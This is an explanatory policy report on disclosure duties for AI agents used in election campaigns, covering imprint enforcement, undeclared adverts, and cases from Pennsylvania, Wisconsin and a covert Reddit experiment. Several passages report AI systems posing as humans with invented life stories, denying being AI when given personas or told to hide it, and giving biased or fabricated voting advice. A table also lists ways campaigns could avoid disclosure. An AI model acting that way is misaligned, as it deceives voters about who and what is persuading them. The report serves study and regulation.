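Imprints were most often illegible because the text was tiny. Some blended into the background, sat behind another image, ran vertically or flashed up at the end of a video. Many campaigners put the imprint in the account's bio or header image even though it would have fitted in the post. Facebook adverts were the most likely to carry an imprint but the least likely to carry a readable one, which suggests that advertisers knew about the duty and did the minimum.

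National parties put an imprint on 93.3% of their items, compared with 60 to 70% for other campaigners, but only half of their imprints were legible. Non-party groups had the highest rate of compliance with the full set of requirements, at 16.3%, while no other type of campaigner reached 6%. Northern Irish parties accounted for nearly half of the local party items with no imprint.

Dommett and colleagues think compliance may be lower among campaigners they did not sample, because parties and registered groups have reputations to protect. The sample leaves out small, unregistered campaigners like Fares First, the invented group with the bus-fare chatbot. The coders also worked on desktop computers, where small text is easier to read than on a phone.

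In the Electoral Commission's survey after the election, 86% of the candidates who replied said they understood the imprint rules and 69% said the rules were easy to meet. In the audit, though, 31% of candidates' items had no imprint. The survey probably attracted the more diligent candidates, but some of those who said they understood the rules must have been wrong.

These figures matter for interpreting the experiments on notices, because nearly everyone in the relevant group saw a notice designed to be read. The British intent notice halved a chatbot's effect after participants had it on screen for ten seconds. If campaigns had to put such a notice on their AI agents, they might comply as British campaigners did with imprints in 2024. The notices would then cut the agents' total influence by about 34% if any notice had the full effect, about 17% if only notices that were readable and at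 most one click away worked, and about 3% if only fully compliant ones worked.

Some of the faults cannot happen in a text message, because the phone sets the size of the letters, but others have close equivalents. A campaign that now puts its imprint in a bio could put its AI notice on the agent's WhatsApp profile, where few voters would look. A notice in the first of twelve messages scrolls off the screen, much as a TikTok imprint disappears after a few seconds.

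### Many reports, no sanctions

By contrast, the UK government's *Electoral Integrity Programme Evaluation Year 2 Report*, prepared by the research company IFF Research, reports that the police and the Electoral Commission opened no formal investigations and imposed no sanctions over digital imprints at the same election. The Commission said in a statement carried by Wired-GOV's *First round of general election spending published* that it had secured compliance "in all cases" without formal enforcement.

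Commission officials told the evaluators that reports of missing or faulty imprints reached double figures every day, which would be between 430 and 4,300 reports over the 43 days from the calling of the election to polling day. Many were wrong because candidates misunderstood the rules and reported rivals who had complied. The Commission did not have the staff to reply, so some of the same people kept reporting lawful material.

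When a complaint was justified, officials told the campaigner how to fix the problem. One official said that campaigners did so straight away in all but two cases. But the Commission gave follow-up checks a low priority and made them only sporadically, so this success rate covers only the cases that were checked.

The evaluators concluded that the authorities had found, reported, investigated and sanctioned non-compliant material as appropriate. They relied mainly on interviews with the police and Commission officials responsible for this work, and acknowledged the risk of bias. *Electoral Integrity Programme evaluation* (2025), a summary of the findings by the housing ministry (MHCLG), adds that the researchers did not gather campaigners' views. Officials and police officers told the evaluators that compliance had been poor early in the campaign. Dommett and colleagues, who sampled posts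 from the eve of polling where they could, found no imprint on nearly a third of their items.

The two records are compatible if the authorities dealt properly with the cases they heard about and never heard about most of the others. Police forces did no monitoring, and the Commission had a small monitoring team but otherwise relied on reports. No sanctions followed an election in which 308 of 991 sampled items had no imprint, so a lack of fines for undeclared AI agents would not show that campaigns were declaring them.

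Police officers said that most reports came from campaigners and that reports from the public were rare. A rival campaign can see a Facebook post but not an agent's private chat with a voter, so the voter would have to report it. None of the voters interviewed for the evaluation showed that they knew how. Several said they would use the social media site's own report button. One had thought of the police but suspected that they "wouldn't be that interested".

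Voters may also not notice when an imprint is missing. In a 2024 survey for the government, 31% of adults in Great Britain were very or fairly certain that they could identify who had promoted a piece of digital campaign material, and 39% were not very or not at all certain. In Scotland, which first required digital imprints in 2014, only 24% were certain and 44% were not. Without an earlier survey for comparison, these figures don't show whether imprints helped, but after ten years of imprints Scots were no more confident than other Britons.

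The evaluators also looked for signs that imprints help the Commission check campaign spending, one of the original reasons for having them. None of the officials they interviewed knew of a case where imprints had helped, but campaigners had not yet filed their spending returns, so the evaluators left the question open.

### Two enforcers for one conversation

Broadly, the Commission deals with material that promotes a party, and the police deal with material that promotes a particular candidate. Each of the 43 police forces in England and Wales has an officer who handles election complaints. The Commission surveyed these officers after the election, and one official recalled that some had asked whether imprints apply to social media, "which is the only thing it mainly applies to".

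Splitting enforcement between the Commission and the police suits leaflets better than conversations. Suppose a registered party's AI agent praises the party's record on buses in its first few replies, then answers a question about the local race by recommending Dana Reyes. The first part of the chat would seem to be a matter for the Commission and the second for the police, although both lack the same imprint. The UK government says the split causes confusion and risks disproportionate enforcement, so the Representation of the People Bill would make the Commission the main enforcer of all imprint rules.

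Police statistics would give little idea of how often imprints are missing even if forces were keener to enforce the rules. Full Fact's *Postal voting in the 2024 general election* reports that people made 1,462 allegations of electoral fraud of all kinds to the police between 2019 and 2023. These led to 11 convictions and four cautions, about one for every hundred allegations. Most of the rest ended with no further action or with words of advice. Most allegations may have been trivial or unfounded, or the police may rarely have pursued them, but the totals don't show which.

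### Reform UK's fine

Herbert (2026), in *Reform UK handed fine after breaking electoral law*, reports that by October 2026 the Commission had fined Reform UK £1,750 for missing imprints and raised the fine to £2,187.50 when the party missed the payment deadline. Reform's accounts on X, Instagram and LinkedIn had carried no imprint from at least November 2025 to January 2026. In February the party also ran an advert without one in the *Telegraph*. The advert promoted the politician Robert Jenrick, and the Commission found that it was meant to help Reform candidates in the May elections.

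The Commission announced the penalty more than five months after the elections the advert was meant to influence, and nearly three years after digital imprints became compulsory. The original fine of £1,750 was less than a tenth of the £20,000 maximum. The penalty puts the breach on the public record and may make the party more careful, but it came too late to help people who saw the advert find out who had paid for it.

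All four breaches were on public display, so anyone could have collected the evidence. Letters are a closer comparison for an AI agent because they arrive privately and can imitate a neighbour. *Reform ordered to pay Electoral Commission fine over campaign material rule breaches* (Barber, 2026) describes two that Reform sent before by-elections. It was published by Left Foot Forward, a progressive site that campaigns against the party. In Gorton and Denton, voters received what looked like a handwritten letter, with no imprint, from Patricia Clegg, a "concerned pensioner" who no longer wanted to vote Labour. A local newspaper, The Mill, exposed it, and the case went to the High Court in February 2026. Reform's lawyers blamed the printing firm for leaving the imprint off, and the judge decided that the candidate, Matt Goodwin, and his election agent should not face sanctions because they had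 taken appropriate steps to correct the mistake.

The other letter went out before the Caerphilly by-election, in the name of an "elderly" neighbour called Andrew Russell. Small print identified it as Reform material, but local people called it deceptive because they didn't know who Russell was. An AI agent that poses as a friendly volunteer and puts the party's address at the foot of its first message could likewise obey an imprint law and still mislead many recipients.

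The Gorton and Denton case also shows that an honest mistake can end without a penalty. If a campaign's AI agent failed to show its disclosure notice, the campaign could blame the software vendor, much as Reform's lawyers blamed the printer. A copy of the letter was enough to prove the omission in Gorton and Denton, but a court would need the vendor's settings and logs to test the campaign's excuse.

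### Larger fines, if anyone finds the breach

The Bill would raise the Commission's maximum fine from £20,000 to £500,000, according to Full Fact's *Briefing on the Elections Bill*. It would also require imprints on material from political entities to give details of the affiliated party, which would address a complaint one Commission official made to the evaluators. The official said that a candidate's imprint need only name the candidate or agent, which means little to a voter who knows only the party.

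Spotlight on Corruption's *Credible Deterrence* (2026) calculates that a £500,000 fine is 1.7 to 2.1% of what each of the two largest parties spends on a campaign. On the same basis, the present maximum fine is less than 0.1%. Even the present maximum would ruin a group like Fares First, which spends about £3,000, so the higher limit matters mainly for parties and wealthy outside groups.

Whether a higher maximum fine deters anyone depends on the chance of detection. Suppose the Commission finds and fines one in every hundred campaigns that hide an AI agent. A campaign that hides one would expect to lose £200 at the present maximum and £5,000 at the new one. If the Commission kept imposing fines of £1,750, the expected loss would be £17.50 under either maximum.

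Spotlight on Corruption, which campaigns for tougher enforcement, reports that the number of investigations the Commission concluded has fallen by 89% since 2019, and the value of its fines by 92%. These figures cover political finance law in general. The declines could partly reflect better behaviour by parties or a deliberate switch to giving advice, which is how the Commission handled imprints in 2024. But with so few investigations, a campaign that considered the risk of enforcement would have little reason to worry.

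The Commission would have to adapt to its new role quickly. Picton and Hawley (2026), in *Loose ends*, report that its chief executive, Vijay Rangarajan, told MPs in late November that there was little time to train parties, candidates and volunteers in the new rules, although staff had been preparing for more than a year. The government has tabled almost 300 amendments to the Bill. Volunteers who run local campaigns, where imprints were most often missing in 2024, will have to learn the resulting rules.

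### Facebook's search for undeclared adverts

Platforms also police political adverts, and they have more staff and data than any election regulator. Facebook asked advertisers to declare political adverts so it could label and archive them, and used its own systems to find undeclared ones. *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement* (Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues, 2022) tested those systems on 33.8 million adverts from around the 2020 American election.

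Worldwide, Facebook missed 61% more undeclared political adverts than it detected. It also labelled many non-political adverts as political, including 55% of those it detected in the United States. Results were much worse in some other countries. According to Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Summary of findings*, the adverts that Facebook missed also disappeared from its public archive. A journalist searching the archive for undeclared political adverts would therefore find only those that Facebook had already caught.

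These results are old. Language models have become far better at reading adverts since 2020, and Meta, Facebook's owner, may have improved its detection a great deal. But deciding which adverts are political is still difficult. Whether an advert about bus fares is political can depend on who is paying for it, which its text may not reveal. An AI agent that opens with an innocent question is even harder to classify.

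Facebook also had every advert on its own servers, but no one holds all the messages that persuasive agents send. A campaign's website chatbot runs on the campaign's own account with a model company, phone companies carry the texts, and WhatsApp encrypts its messages so it cannot read them in transit. The model company may be able to see the conversations, but election law does not require it to check for missing notices.

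### Europe after Meta and Google left

The Facebook audit has become more relevant in the EU since Meta and Google stopped accepting political adverts there, because any that still appear are ones that somebody failed to declare or the company failed to recognise. Google announced its decision in November 2024 and Meta in July 2025, and both blamed the EU's political advertising rules, which took full effect on 10 October 2025.

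Facebook temporarily banned political adverts in the United States after the 2020 election, but Le Pochat and colleagues found that advertisers kept running undeclared ones during the ban. A political advert that runs despite a ban has no sponsor label and no entry in an archive of political adverts, both of which it would have had if the platform still sold political advertising and the advertiser had declared it.

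The labelling system relies on companies that sell advertising, and it is weaker now that the two best equipped to comply have stopped selling political ads in Europe. Smaller publishers remain, as do agencies that run chatbots for campaigns, and the agencies would have to label the conversations. An agency could also turn European campaigns away, as Meta did. A party that wanted an agent would then build one itself, and would not have to label it.

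The withdrawal also makes the official figures misleading. A sharp fall in the number of labelled political adverts in Europe after 2025 could mean that parties are campaigning less, or that they have moved to free posts, influencers and chatbots that nobody has to label. Anyone using an advert archive to measure online campaigning would need to know which platforms had stopped selling political adverts.

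Under EU law, fines for breaking the political advertising rules can reach 6% of a sponsor's annual income or budget, or 6% of a company's worldwide turnover. A provider whose system fails to disclose that it is an AI can also be fined up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. It is too early to judge this disclosure duty by its fines, because it has applied only since 2 August 2026 and enforcement can be slow. The British regulator took about nine months to fine Reform for omissions that anyone could see.

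An audit would give results sooner. Researchers could open the chatbot on each party's website and check whether it says it is an AI, much as Dommett and colleagues checked posts. They could not do the same for agents that text or call voters from a campaign's own list unless enough people on the list shared the messages they received.

### The fake Biden call

The best-known American case of AI in election messages led to large penalties, though not for failing to disclose the AI. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a call in which an imitation of Joe Biden's voice urged them to save their vote for November. A magician told NBC News that the political consultant Steve Kramer had paid him $150 to make the recording, and Kramer admitted he was behind the call.

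The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) fined Kramer $6 million under the Truth in Caller ID Act, which forbids callers to fake a number in order to defraud or cause harm. The calls had displayed the number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party. Lingo Telecom, a phone company that carried the calls, paid $1 million to settle a case about vouching for the number without proper checks.

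New Hampshire prosecuted Kramer under election law for voter suppression and for impersonating a candidate. His defence argued, among other things, that Biden had not entered the state's primary and so was not a candidate in it. A jury acquitted him of all charges in June 2025, though he did receive a large fine under the technical rule about telephone numbers. This gives some support to simple disclosure duties, since a regulator can prove that a number was false or a notice missing without showing what the caller meant voters to believe.

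In February 2024, the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial voices under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. FCC rules require a call with an artificial voice to begin by identifying who is responsible for it. An AI agent that phones American voters therefore seems to be required to name its sponsor, even where election law does not require disclosure.

Investigators had several advantages in New Hampshire that they would lack with a conversational agent. Every voter heard the same recording, so one copy was evidence about all the calls. The voice was famous, and the message was odd because presidents don't usually ask their supporters to stay at home. The woman whose number appeared on people's phones also had good reason to complain. An agent that uses an ordinary name and talks sensibly about bus fares wouldn't give people similar reasons to be suspicious.

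### Regulators that cannot act

The Federal Election Commission enforces the federal disclaimer rules, but it needs the votes of four of its six commissioners to open an investigation. It lost its quorum at the start of May 2025 and did not regain it that year. Without it, staff could still publish campaign accounts and receive complaints, but the agency could not open new investigations or impose penalties. A fall in its enforcement cases in 2025 therefore does not indicate whether campaigns were following the rules.

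California's bot law, SB 1001, is even harder to assess from its cases. The statute names no enforcer, so no agency has the job of receiving or counting complaints about undeclared bots. A prosecutor would also have to prove both kinds of intent to deceive, and might reasonably drop a complaint about a bot that had misled voters. Under the failed amendment, AB 410, a missing notice would have been enough to prove a breach, and prosecutors' case numbers would have been a better guide to how many campaigns were hiding their bots.

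## Case reports of AI agents in politics, and how disclosure is avoided

Regulators have recorded almost no cases involving persuasive AI agents, so the public knows about these agents mainly from journalists, the companies that sell them, and a research team that admitted using them in secret. The companies supply most of the figures, and outsiders have rarely been able to check them.

### Calls in Pennsylvania and texts in Wisconsin

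In December 2023, an AI caller named Ashley began phoning Pennsylvania voters for Shamaine Daniels, a Democrat running for the US House. Ashley introduced itself as an artificial intelligence volunteer for her campaign, disclosing in one sentence both that it was an AI and who sponsored the call. Its maker, Civox, also gave it a robotic voice so that voters would not mistake it for a person.

Few other campaigns seem to have done the same. Since the FCC ruled on AI voices two months later, campaigns have generally needed people's consent before calling their mobile phones with an AI voice. In April 2026, Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) still described AI agents that phone voters to persuade them as "on the horizon".

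Texting agents have spread faster, and the fullest account of one comes from Wisconsin. Chris Taylor, a liberal judge, won a seat on the state Supreme Court by a wide margin in April 2026. Defend Our Courts, an outside group supporting Taylor, worked with Convos to text voters it considered undecided. One message, quoted in Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026), offered to answer questions about Taylor's record and described the sender as "a virtual assistant".

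Most recipients probably understood that they were texting a machine. But "virtual assistant" is also a job title for remote office workers, and the European Commission considers "assistant" too vague for an AI notice. The quoted words omit the name Defend Our Courts and present the agent as a source of answers, although the group was using it to help Taylor win. Joe Bachman, the group's co-founder, said the aim was to give voters the information they needed, "to educate them".

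Both organisations described the arrangement to the station, so it clearly existed, but the figures are their own. Defend Our Courts said that more than 1.1 million people got a text and over 10,000 replied, or about 0.9%. That is far below the 5 to 10% reply rate that Vector Political's partner gave NPR. His own totals, however, imply that only 0.8 to 1.2% of texts led to a conversation, which is close to the Defend Our Courts rate. The 5 to 10% figure may include people who replied only to say "stop".

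If about 0.9% is typical, agents have less influence than Vector Political's percentages suggest. Even if all 10,000 people who replied in Wisconsin had a full conversation and 2% switched to Taylor, as in the American experiment by Lin and colleagues, Taylor would have gained only about 200 votes, too few to matter in such a lopsided race.

Tom Carroll, the chief executive of Convos, told the station that the company's software differs from ChatGPT because it relies only on data from the client. Even if that is true, it does not make the agent neutral. An agent limited to information from Taylor's supporters is unlikely to give a voter a good reason to choose her opponent.

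### What vendors say about disclosure

Convos worked with ten campaigns in 2025 and hoped for more than a hundred in 2026, according to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026). By July it had about half that number. Outside the few places that require a notice, each campaign decides whether to tell voters that they are texting an AI. In Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*, Andrew Missey, another founder of Convos, says the firm encourages clients to disclose the AI in the opening text. None of these reports includes the share of clients that follow this advice.

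Missey also says that some people reply more readily and talk for longer when they know they are talking to an AI. He calls this evidence anecdotal. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's survey found that people were about equally willing to talk to an AI and a human. Carroll told Deseret News (2026) that personalised outreach will work only if campaigns are open about using AI instead of volunteers.

Josh Justice runs Peerly, a texting platform that competes with the AI vendors. He told NPR that campaigns should reveal immediately that voters are talking to persuasive bots, which would combine an AI-identity disclosure with a partial intent disclosure. He has a commercial reason to want strict rules for his rivals, but the vendors' clients are nervous too. Vector Political's partner called public opinion of the tool "very muddy". Ace Parsi, the West Virginia candidate who dislikes AI, is unusual in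 discussing his agent openly. He told CBS News that using it was probably the most complicated decision of his campaign.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They posted more than 1,700, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. The accounts posed as a male survivor of statutory rape, a Black man critical of Black Lives Matter and a worker at a domestic violence shelter, among others. For some comments, a second model read the posting history of the user being answered and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, so that the first model could tailor its argument.

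Users of this forum ask others to persuade them, so a notice of persuasive intent would have told them little. The researchers hid that an AI was writing the comments and that a university was behind them. They told the moderators afterwards that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible, and apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

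The university's ethics committee had warned that the experiment would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but its advice was not binding, a spokesperson told 404 Media. The university later gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and Reddit banned the accounts. The researchers decided not to publish their results.

Their draft reported that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, measured by how often a comment led someone to mark their view as changed, according to iAfrica. This is weak evidence about campaign agents, because much of the effect may have come from the false life stories, and the human comments came from ordinary users who may have put little effort into them. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a later analysis of 1,532 of the comments, focuses on how the AI used invented identities to gain authority. The comments are available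 for others to study, unlike any campaign's texts.

### How well people and platforms spot a covert agent

The Zurich draft reports that forum users never raised concerns that an AI might have written the comments. Some may have suspected it but kept quiet, because the forum's rules forbid accusing other users of arguing in bad faith.

Reddit's chief legal officer said the company had detected many of the fake accounts, according to a statement quoted by Deccan Herald, but he gave no number. His claim could be true even though the experiment ran for months, because readers see only an account's comments, while the platform can also see how the account behaves.

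Nearly everyone in the British experiment on notices recognised the AI, but people are much less sure in other settings. In *RealityTest* (2026), a UK AI Security Institute study of 503 British adults, 62.6% said they had at some point been unsure whether they were dealing with a human or an AI. Most of their examples concerned customer service. The study also cites Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), who found that listeners correctly identified AI-generated speech only about 60% of the time.

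### Asking the agent whether it is an AI

A voter who suspects they are talking to an AI can ask, and EU law requires a truthful answer. But whether they get one depends on the model and its operator's instructions.

Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure By Design*, asked six text models whether they were AIs, using 20 phrasings such as "Are you a human?" When the instructions described only a helpful assistant, most models nearly always said they were AIs. When the instructions said something like "You are a female called Jane who is 20 years old", most said so less than half the time. With a further instruction never to disclose it, every model did so less than 1.5% of the time. When the researchers then added an instruction to always disclose when asked, the rate stayed below 25%.

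A campaign could therefore unintentionally cause its agent to deny being an AI. If Fares First gave its chatbot only the name Maya and a friendly personality, the chatbot might deny being an AI without being told to. California's bot law covers only intentional deception.

Explicit instructions to keep up a human character are even more effective at preventing disclosure. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, tested three commercial models with such an instruction, putting five plain questions to each model 20 times. The questions included "Are you a bot?" and a complaint that deceiving people with AI is unethical. None of the 300 replies disclosed that they came from an AI.

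A professional role can have a similar effect on models that anyone can download. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) tested 16 such models with questions about their knowledge and expertise. They acknowledged being AIs in at least 99.8% of answers under neutral instructions, but in only 36.2% when playing a professional. On the opening question, the rate was 35.4% for a financial adviser and 3.8% for a neurosurgeon. The questions did not directly ask whether the speaker was an AI.

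Researchers wrote the questions in all these tests, whereas *RealityTest* collected questions from 784 people in 49 countries. Participants read or heard part of a conversation and gave the reply they would use to find out whether the other side was an AI. Only 31% asked directly, and 37% did not clearly try to find out. Others asked personal questions such as "Are you married?" or requested a video call.

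Even when people asked directly, the 17 text models disclosed that they were AI between 8% and 92% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4o did so in 13% of cases and its later GPT-5.1 in 86%. Newer models may therefore be more honest, though there was no steady trend across companies. The wording of the question explained more of the variation than the choice of model.

In further tests, the best-performing models disclosed that they were AI 52 to 78% of the time when given a role to play. A one-sentence instruction to hide it reduced this to between 3 and 27%.

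If 100 voters wondered whether a campaign's agent was human and behaved like the people in this study, about 31 would ask directly. If the campaign used one of the best models and gave it a role, 16 to 24 of those 31 would get a truthful answer. If it also told the model to hide that it was an AI, one to eight would. The real numbers would probably be lower, because the participants were told to find out and voters may not bother.

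No model in these tests played the role of a political canvasser, and none was asked who was paying or whether it had instructions to persuade, although a voter might care more about those answers.

### Ways around a disclosure duty

In the table, "documented" means that somebody has done it outside an experiment with willing participants, "tested" means that researchers have tried it in such an experiment, and "conjectured" means neither.

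| Way of avoiding the duty | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Using a channel that the law's definition omits | Documented, though campaigns have other reasons to use it |
| Acting through an outside group | Documented |
| Acting through an unregistered individual | Documented for a robocall, conjectured for conversations |
| Having a person pass on the AI's words | Documented in research, conjectured for campaigns |
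| Presenting persuasion as information | Documented and tested |
| Giving a notice that nobody reads | Documented for imprints and adverts, tested in chats |
| Running a downloadable model from abroad | Conjectured, though researchers have tested parts of it |

British imprint rules don't cover SMS, and Canadian and EU sponsor rules don't cover a group's own chatbot, but campaigns would use these channels anyway. Justice told NPR that texting is one of the few ways left to reach large numbers of voters directly, now that people have given up landlines and distrust strangers at the door. A campaign can fall outside a disclosure rule without trying to, so its choice of channel is weak evidence that it meant to avoid disclosure.

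The Wisconsin case shows how a campaign can distance itself from messages sent by outside groups. When the station asked about the AI texts, Taylor's spokesperson said the campaign "can't control the activity of outside groups in this race". Using outside groups for such messages predates AI agents. In the 2025 contest for a seat on the same court, a group backed by Elon Musk was behind misleading adverts and text messages, according to the Associated Press' *A group funded by Musk is behind deceptive ads and texts* (2025). The Nation (2024) warned that the AI labels then under discussion would affect only official campaign committees and do nothing about anonymous dirty tricks.

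An individual can go further and avoid registering at all. The documented case is Steve Kramer's fake Biden call, which played a recording rather than conversing with recipients.

AI wrote the Zurich researchers' comments, but the researchers read each one before posting it, at a rate of about a dozen a day. Laws that cover only bots acting "autonomously", as California's failed AB 410 would have, might not apply to this arrangement. A campaign could review messages this way with little labor. If the 10,000 conversations in Wisconsin had involved five AI replies each, and a volunteer had needed 20 seconds to approve a reply, the 50,000 approvals would have taken about 280 hours, or two people working seven hours a day for 20 days. Under the EU guidelines, however, a human sender removes the duty to disclose only after a proper review, and a 20-second glance may not qualify.

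Campaigns already disguise persuasion as information in print. Before the 2025 Wisconsin election, voters received mailers that looked like local newspapers, and Wisconsin Public Radio traced two of them to the company Metric Media. The disguise does not fool everyone, as one recipient told the man delivering them that they were garbage. Persuasion is harder to recognize when it comes from an agent that offers to answer questions, because the agent does answer them. In Lin and colleagues' American experiment, the AI shifted participants' preferences even though they had read that it was neutral.

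Poor notices are common in ordinary campaigning, where the British audit found tiny and fleeting imprints. In the 2026 Texas Senate race, Ken Paxton's advert showing his rival John Cornyn dancing with a Democrat disclosed its use of AI in small print, according to Deseret News, while Cornyn's AI-made reply carried no disclosure. Chat notices have similar weaknesses. Many users of the shopping chatbot overlooked its sponsorship notice, and Gausen and colleagues point out that the AI notices on Claude and Character.AI appear in a small font, perhaps deliberately, to keep users immersed while technically meeting the rules.

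The foreign route that Lin warns about combines findings from separate studies. The small model that Hackenburg and colleagues trained to persuade can be downloaded, as can several of the models that hid their identity in Gausen and colleagues' study. None of the deployments described above used this route, so it is unclear how much of a problem it is in practice.

### When a voter asks an assistant how to vote

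General-purpose assistants reach many more voters than campaign agents do, and the voters start the conversation themselves. *Voters are increasingly using AI chatbots to fact-check and compare candidates* (Javaid, 2026) reports that some Americans asked AI to research their ballots for the 2026 midterms and to decide who to vote for. *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly* (Erikson, 2026) reports that nearly 5% of British voters had already used a chatbot to help decide their vote before the local elections in May. By comparison, texting voters in Wisconsin produced about 9 replies for every 1,000 people texted.

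Chatbots' voting advice can be wrong without anyone paying for it or intending it. The Dutch data protection authority tested popular chatbots before the Netherlands' 2025 parliamentary election and found that they recommended two of the 15 parties far too often. In a later test, before the March 2026 municipal elections, chatbots recommended local parties less often than national ones. Erikson attributes this to the models having little information about local parties.

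An American consultant, Matt Lusty, told Deseret News about a similar error. In 2024 he asked ChatGPT whom he should vote for as a "MAGA Republican", and it recommended a candidate based on a Trump endorsement that did not exist. As far as anyone knows, no sponsor was involved, and a campaign that benefited from the answer would have had nothing to disclose.

A developer could deliberately bias the advice through training or instructions. Erikson notes that a chatbot's owner could promote a party, and that governments could pressure the American companies that own most popular chatbots. The hidden persuasion that Velez and colleagues tested had little effect, but their chatbot had to wait for a chance to raise the subject. A voter who asks for a recommendation gives the assistant that chance immediately and expects it to take a side.

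Sponsorship law does not easily cover advice that a developer has deliberately tilted, because the developer has paid no platform to publish it and need not be a registered campaigner. A notice of the developer's intent would be more useful to voters, but only the developer could write one, and a developer secretly favouring a party would be unlikely to.

Advertising is easier to regulate because somebody pays for it. OpenAI was testing adverts in ChatGPT in 2026, and Erikson warns that chatbots could include sponsored political content in their answers. If a party paid OpenAI to show a message beside an answer, the payment would probably trigger sponsor rules in Britain and the EU, and in Canada during a regulated period. A payment that changed the answer itself would be harder to label, because a "sponsored" notice at the top of the chat would not tell the voter which sentences the party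 had influenced.

Outside researchers can detect a political bias in a public AI assistant even if nobody admits to one. They can describe the same voter to it many times, or a range of different voters, and count how often it recommends each party. The Dutch authority's results show that this works. Researchers cannot tell from such results whether the bias comes from the training data, web pages that campaigns wrote for AI models to find, a decision by the company or a payment, and those causes would call for different rules.

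## Proposals for a disclosure duty written for conversations

Most of the gaps in sponsorship rules exist because lawmakers wrote the rules for material that looks the same to everyone. The most detailed plan for a rule that fits conversations is Lin's brief for Mila, which was written for Canada, though Lin hopes other democracies will copy it. The plan and its rivals can be judged by what the voter learns, whether a regulator can check compliance, how much the rule burdens a small campaigner, how it affects privacy and anonymity, and who could still avoid it.

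### Lin's plan

Elections Canada could carry out part of the plan through new guidance, as it did when it decided paid influencer posts count as advertising. The guidance would say that a campaign incurs a placement cost when it pays a website to embed its chatbot, a platform to promote it, or a distributor for each conversation. The chatbot would then need a tagline during the regulated periods. It might still not appear in a public advert registry. According to Mondaq's *2025 election compliance*, platforms mainly in English must keep a registry only if they have at least three million monthly visits, and those mainly in French only if they have at least one million. Each registry entry must also include a copy of the advert, and a chatbot has no fixed text to copy.

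Guidance could also ask campaigns to list chatbot costs separately in their expense returns, under headings such as development, service fees, charges from the model company and human oversight. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) points out that American candidates may report AI software together with other technical tools, and that those who use free AI tools report no AI spending. Separate headings would fix only the first problem.

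The model company's charges may also be a small part of the cost. The advertising test by Chen and colleagues implies a computing cost of about five cents per conversation, or about $500 for the 10,000 conversations in Wisconsin. Getting those conversations took 1.1 million texts, which would cost $11,000 at one cent each. Returns would therefore also need to show the cost of delivering the texts.

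The rest of Lin's plan needs a statute, because guidance cannot extend taglines to a chatbot on a party's own website or to the months between elections. Lin wants Parliament to require, all year round, a notice that stays visible throughout the conversation, identifies the chatbot as an AI and names its sponsor. Canada's Chief Electoral Officer recommended in 2024 that all AI-generated electoral communications, paid or unpaid, carry a marker, but this is not yet law. Lin would word the marker rule to cover conversations and also require sponsors to keep records.

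The record-keeping duty would apply only in the regulated periods, so between elections a regulator who doubted a notice would have no instructions to check it against. Parliament could fix this by giving both duties the same dates.

The plan would presume that a chatbot run by a party, candidate or regulated outside group is partisan, so the regulator would not have to classify each reply. Lin would exempt news organisations, academic research and "individual voter use on a non-commercial basis". The last exemption is presumably meant to protect people who ask a chatbot about politics, but someone who built a chatbot in their spare time to canvass thousands of strangers could claim it too.

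American proposals are narrower. Representative Shontel Brown's October 2026 federal proposal would require an AI label on simulated video or audio of candidates, so it would not cover typed conversations. A New Jersey bill, which PRIA's *NJ A4729* lists as still in committee, would require disclosure when generative AI runs a chatbot that provides election information. It could cover neutral voting guides as well as campaign agents, and its summary does not mention sponsors.

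### Keeping a record

Canada already requires records of one-to-one campaigning by telephone. Under the *Canada Elections Act* (2000), a firm hired to call voters must see its client's identification. Both must register with the telecoms regulator within 48 hours of the first call, and the regulator publishes the registrations within 30 days of polling day. The firm must keep every script and recorded message and a list of the numbers it called for three years after the election period, and the client must keep the same material for one year.

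The Act requires a copy of "each unique script", which does not work for software that writes new sentences for every voter. The law would have to treat either each transcript or the agent's instructions as the script. Lin chooses the instructions and would have sponsors keep a document that states what the chatbot may promote or oppose, which claims and topics it must avoid, when it must refer a conversation to someone else, where it operates and which AI service it uses. This document would cost little to keep, reveal nothing about voters and give a regulator a specific record to request.

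But the instructions show only what the campaign ordered, and a chatbot can invent a promise that is not in them. A campaign can also train the model to persuade, or use a second model to pick the most persuasive replies, as Hackenburg and colleagues did, and still file instructions such as "answer questions about local services". The record should therefore cover any training or reply selection aimed at persuasion.

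California's telephone rule offers a model for exempting small campaigns. It applies to campaigns that pay for 500 or more similar calls, whether people or machines make them, according to Counsel Stack's *California Statutes*. Each call must name a candidate or committee that paid for or authorised it, and the campaign must keep the script. The rule exempts calls made by volunteers, the candidate or the campaign manager, and bars committees from hiring phone banks that do not make the required disclosure, according to Public.Law's *Government Code section 84310*. A similar exemption in a law on AI agents would protect people who talk to voters themselves but not people who run software. However, California also exempts calls paid for by independent groups, and copying that exemption would free a group like Defend Our Courts from the duty to disclose.

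### Reading a sample of conversations

Researchers know little about how campaigns use AI, partly because platforms share little data. *When it Comes to Understanding AI's Impact on Elections*, from New York University's research centre CSMaP, reports that months of work on a database of AI in political communications turned up just 71 examples. Who Targets Me's *Restoring the Integrity of UK Election Campaigns* proposes that platforms and AI companies supply real-time random samples of political content, including users' prompts and the AI's answers, in a form that protects privacy.

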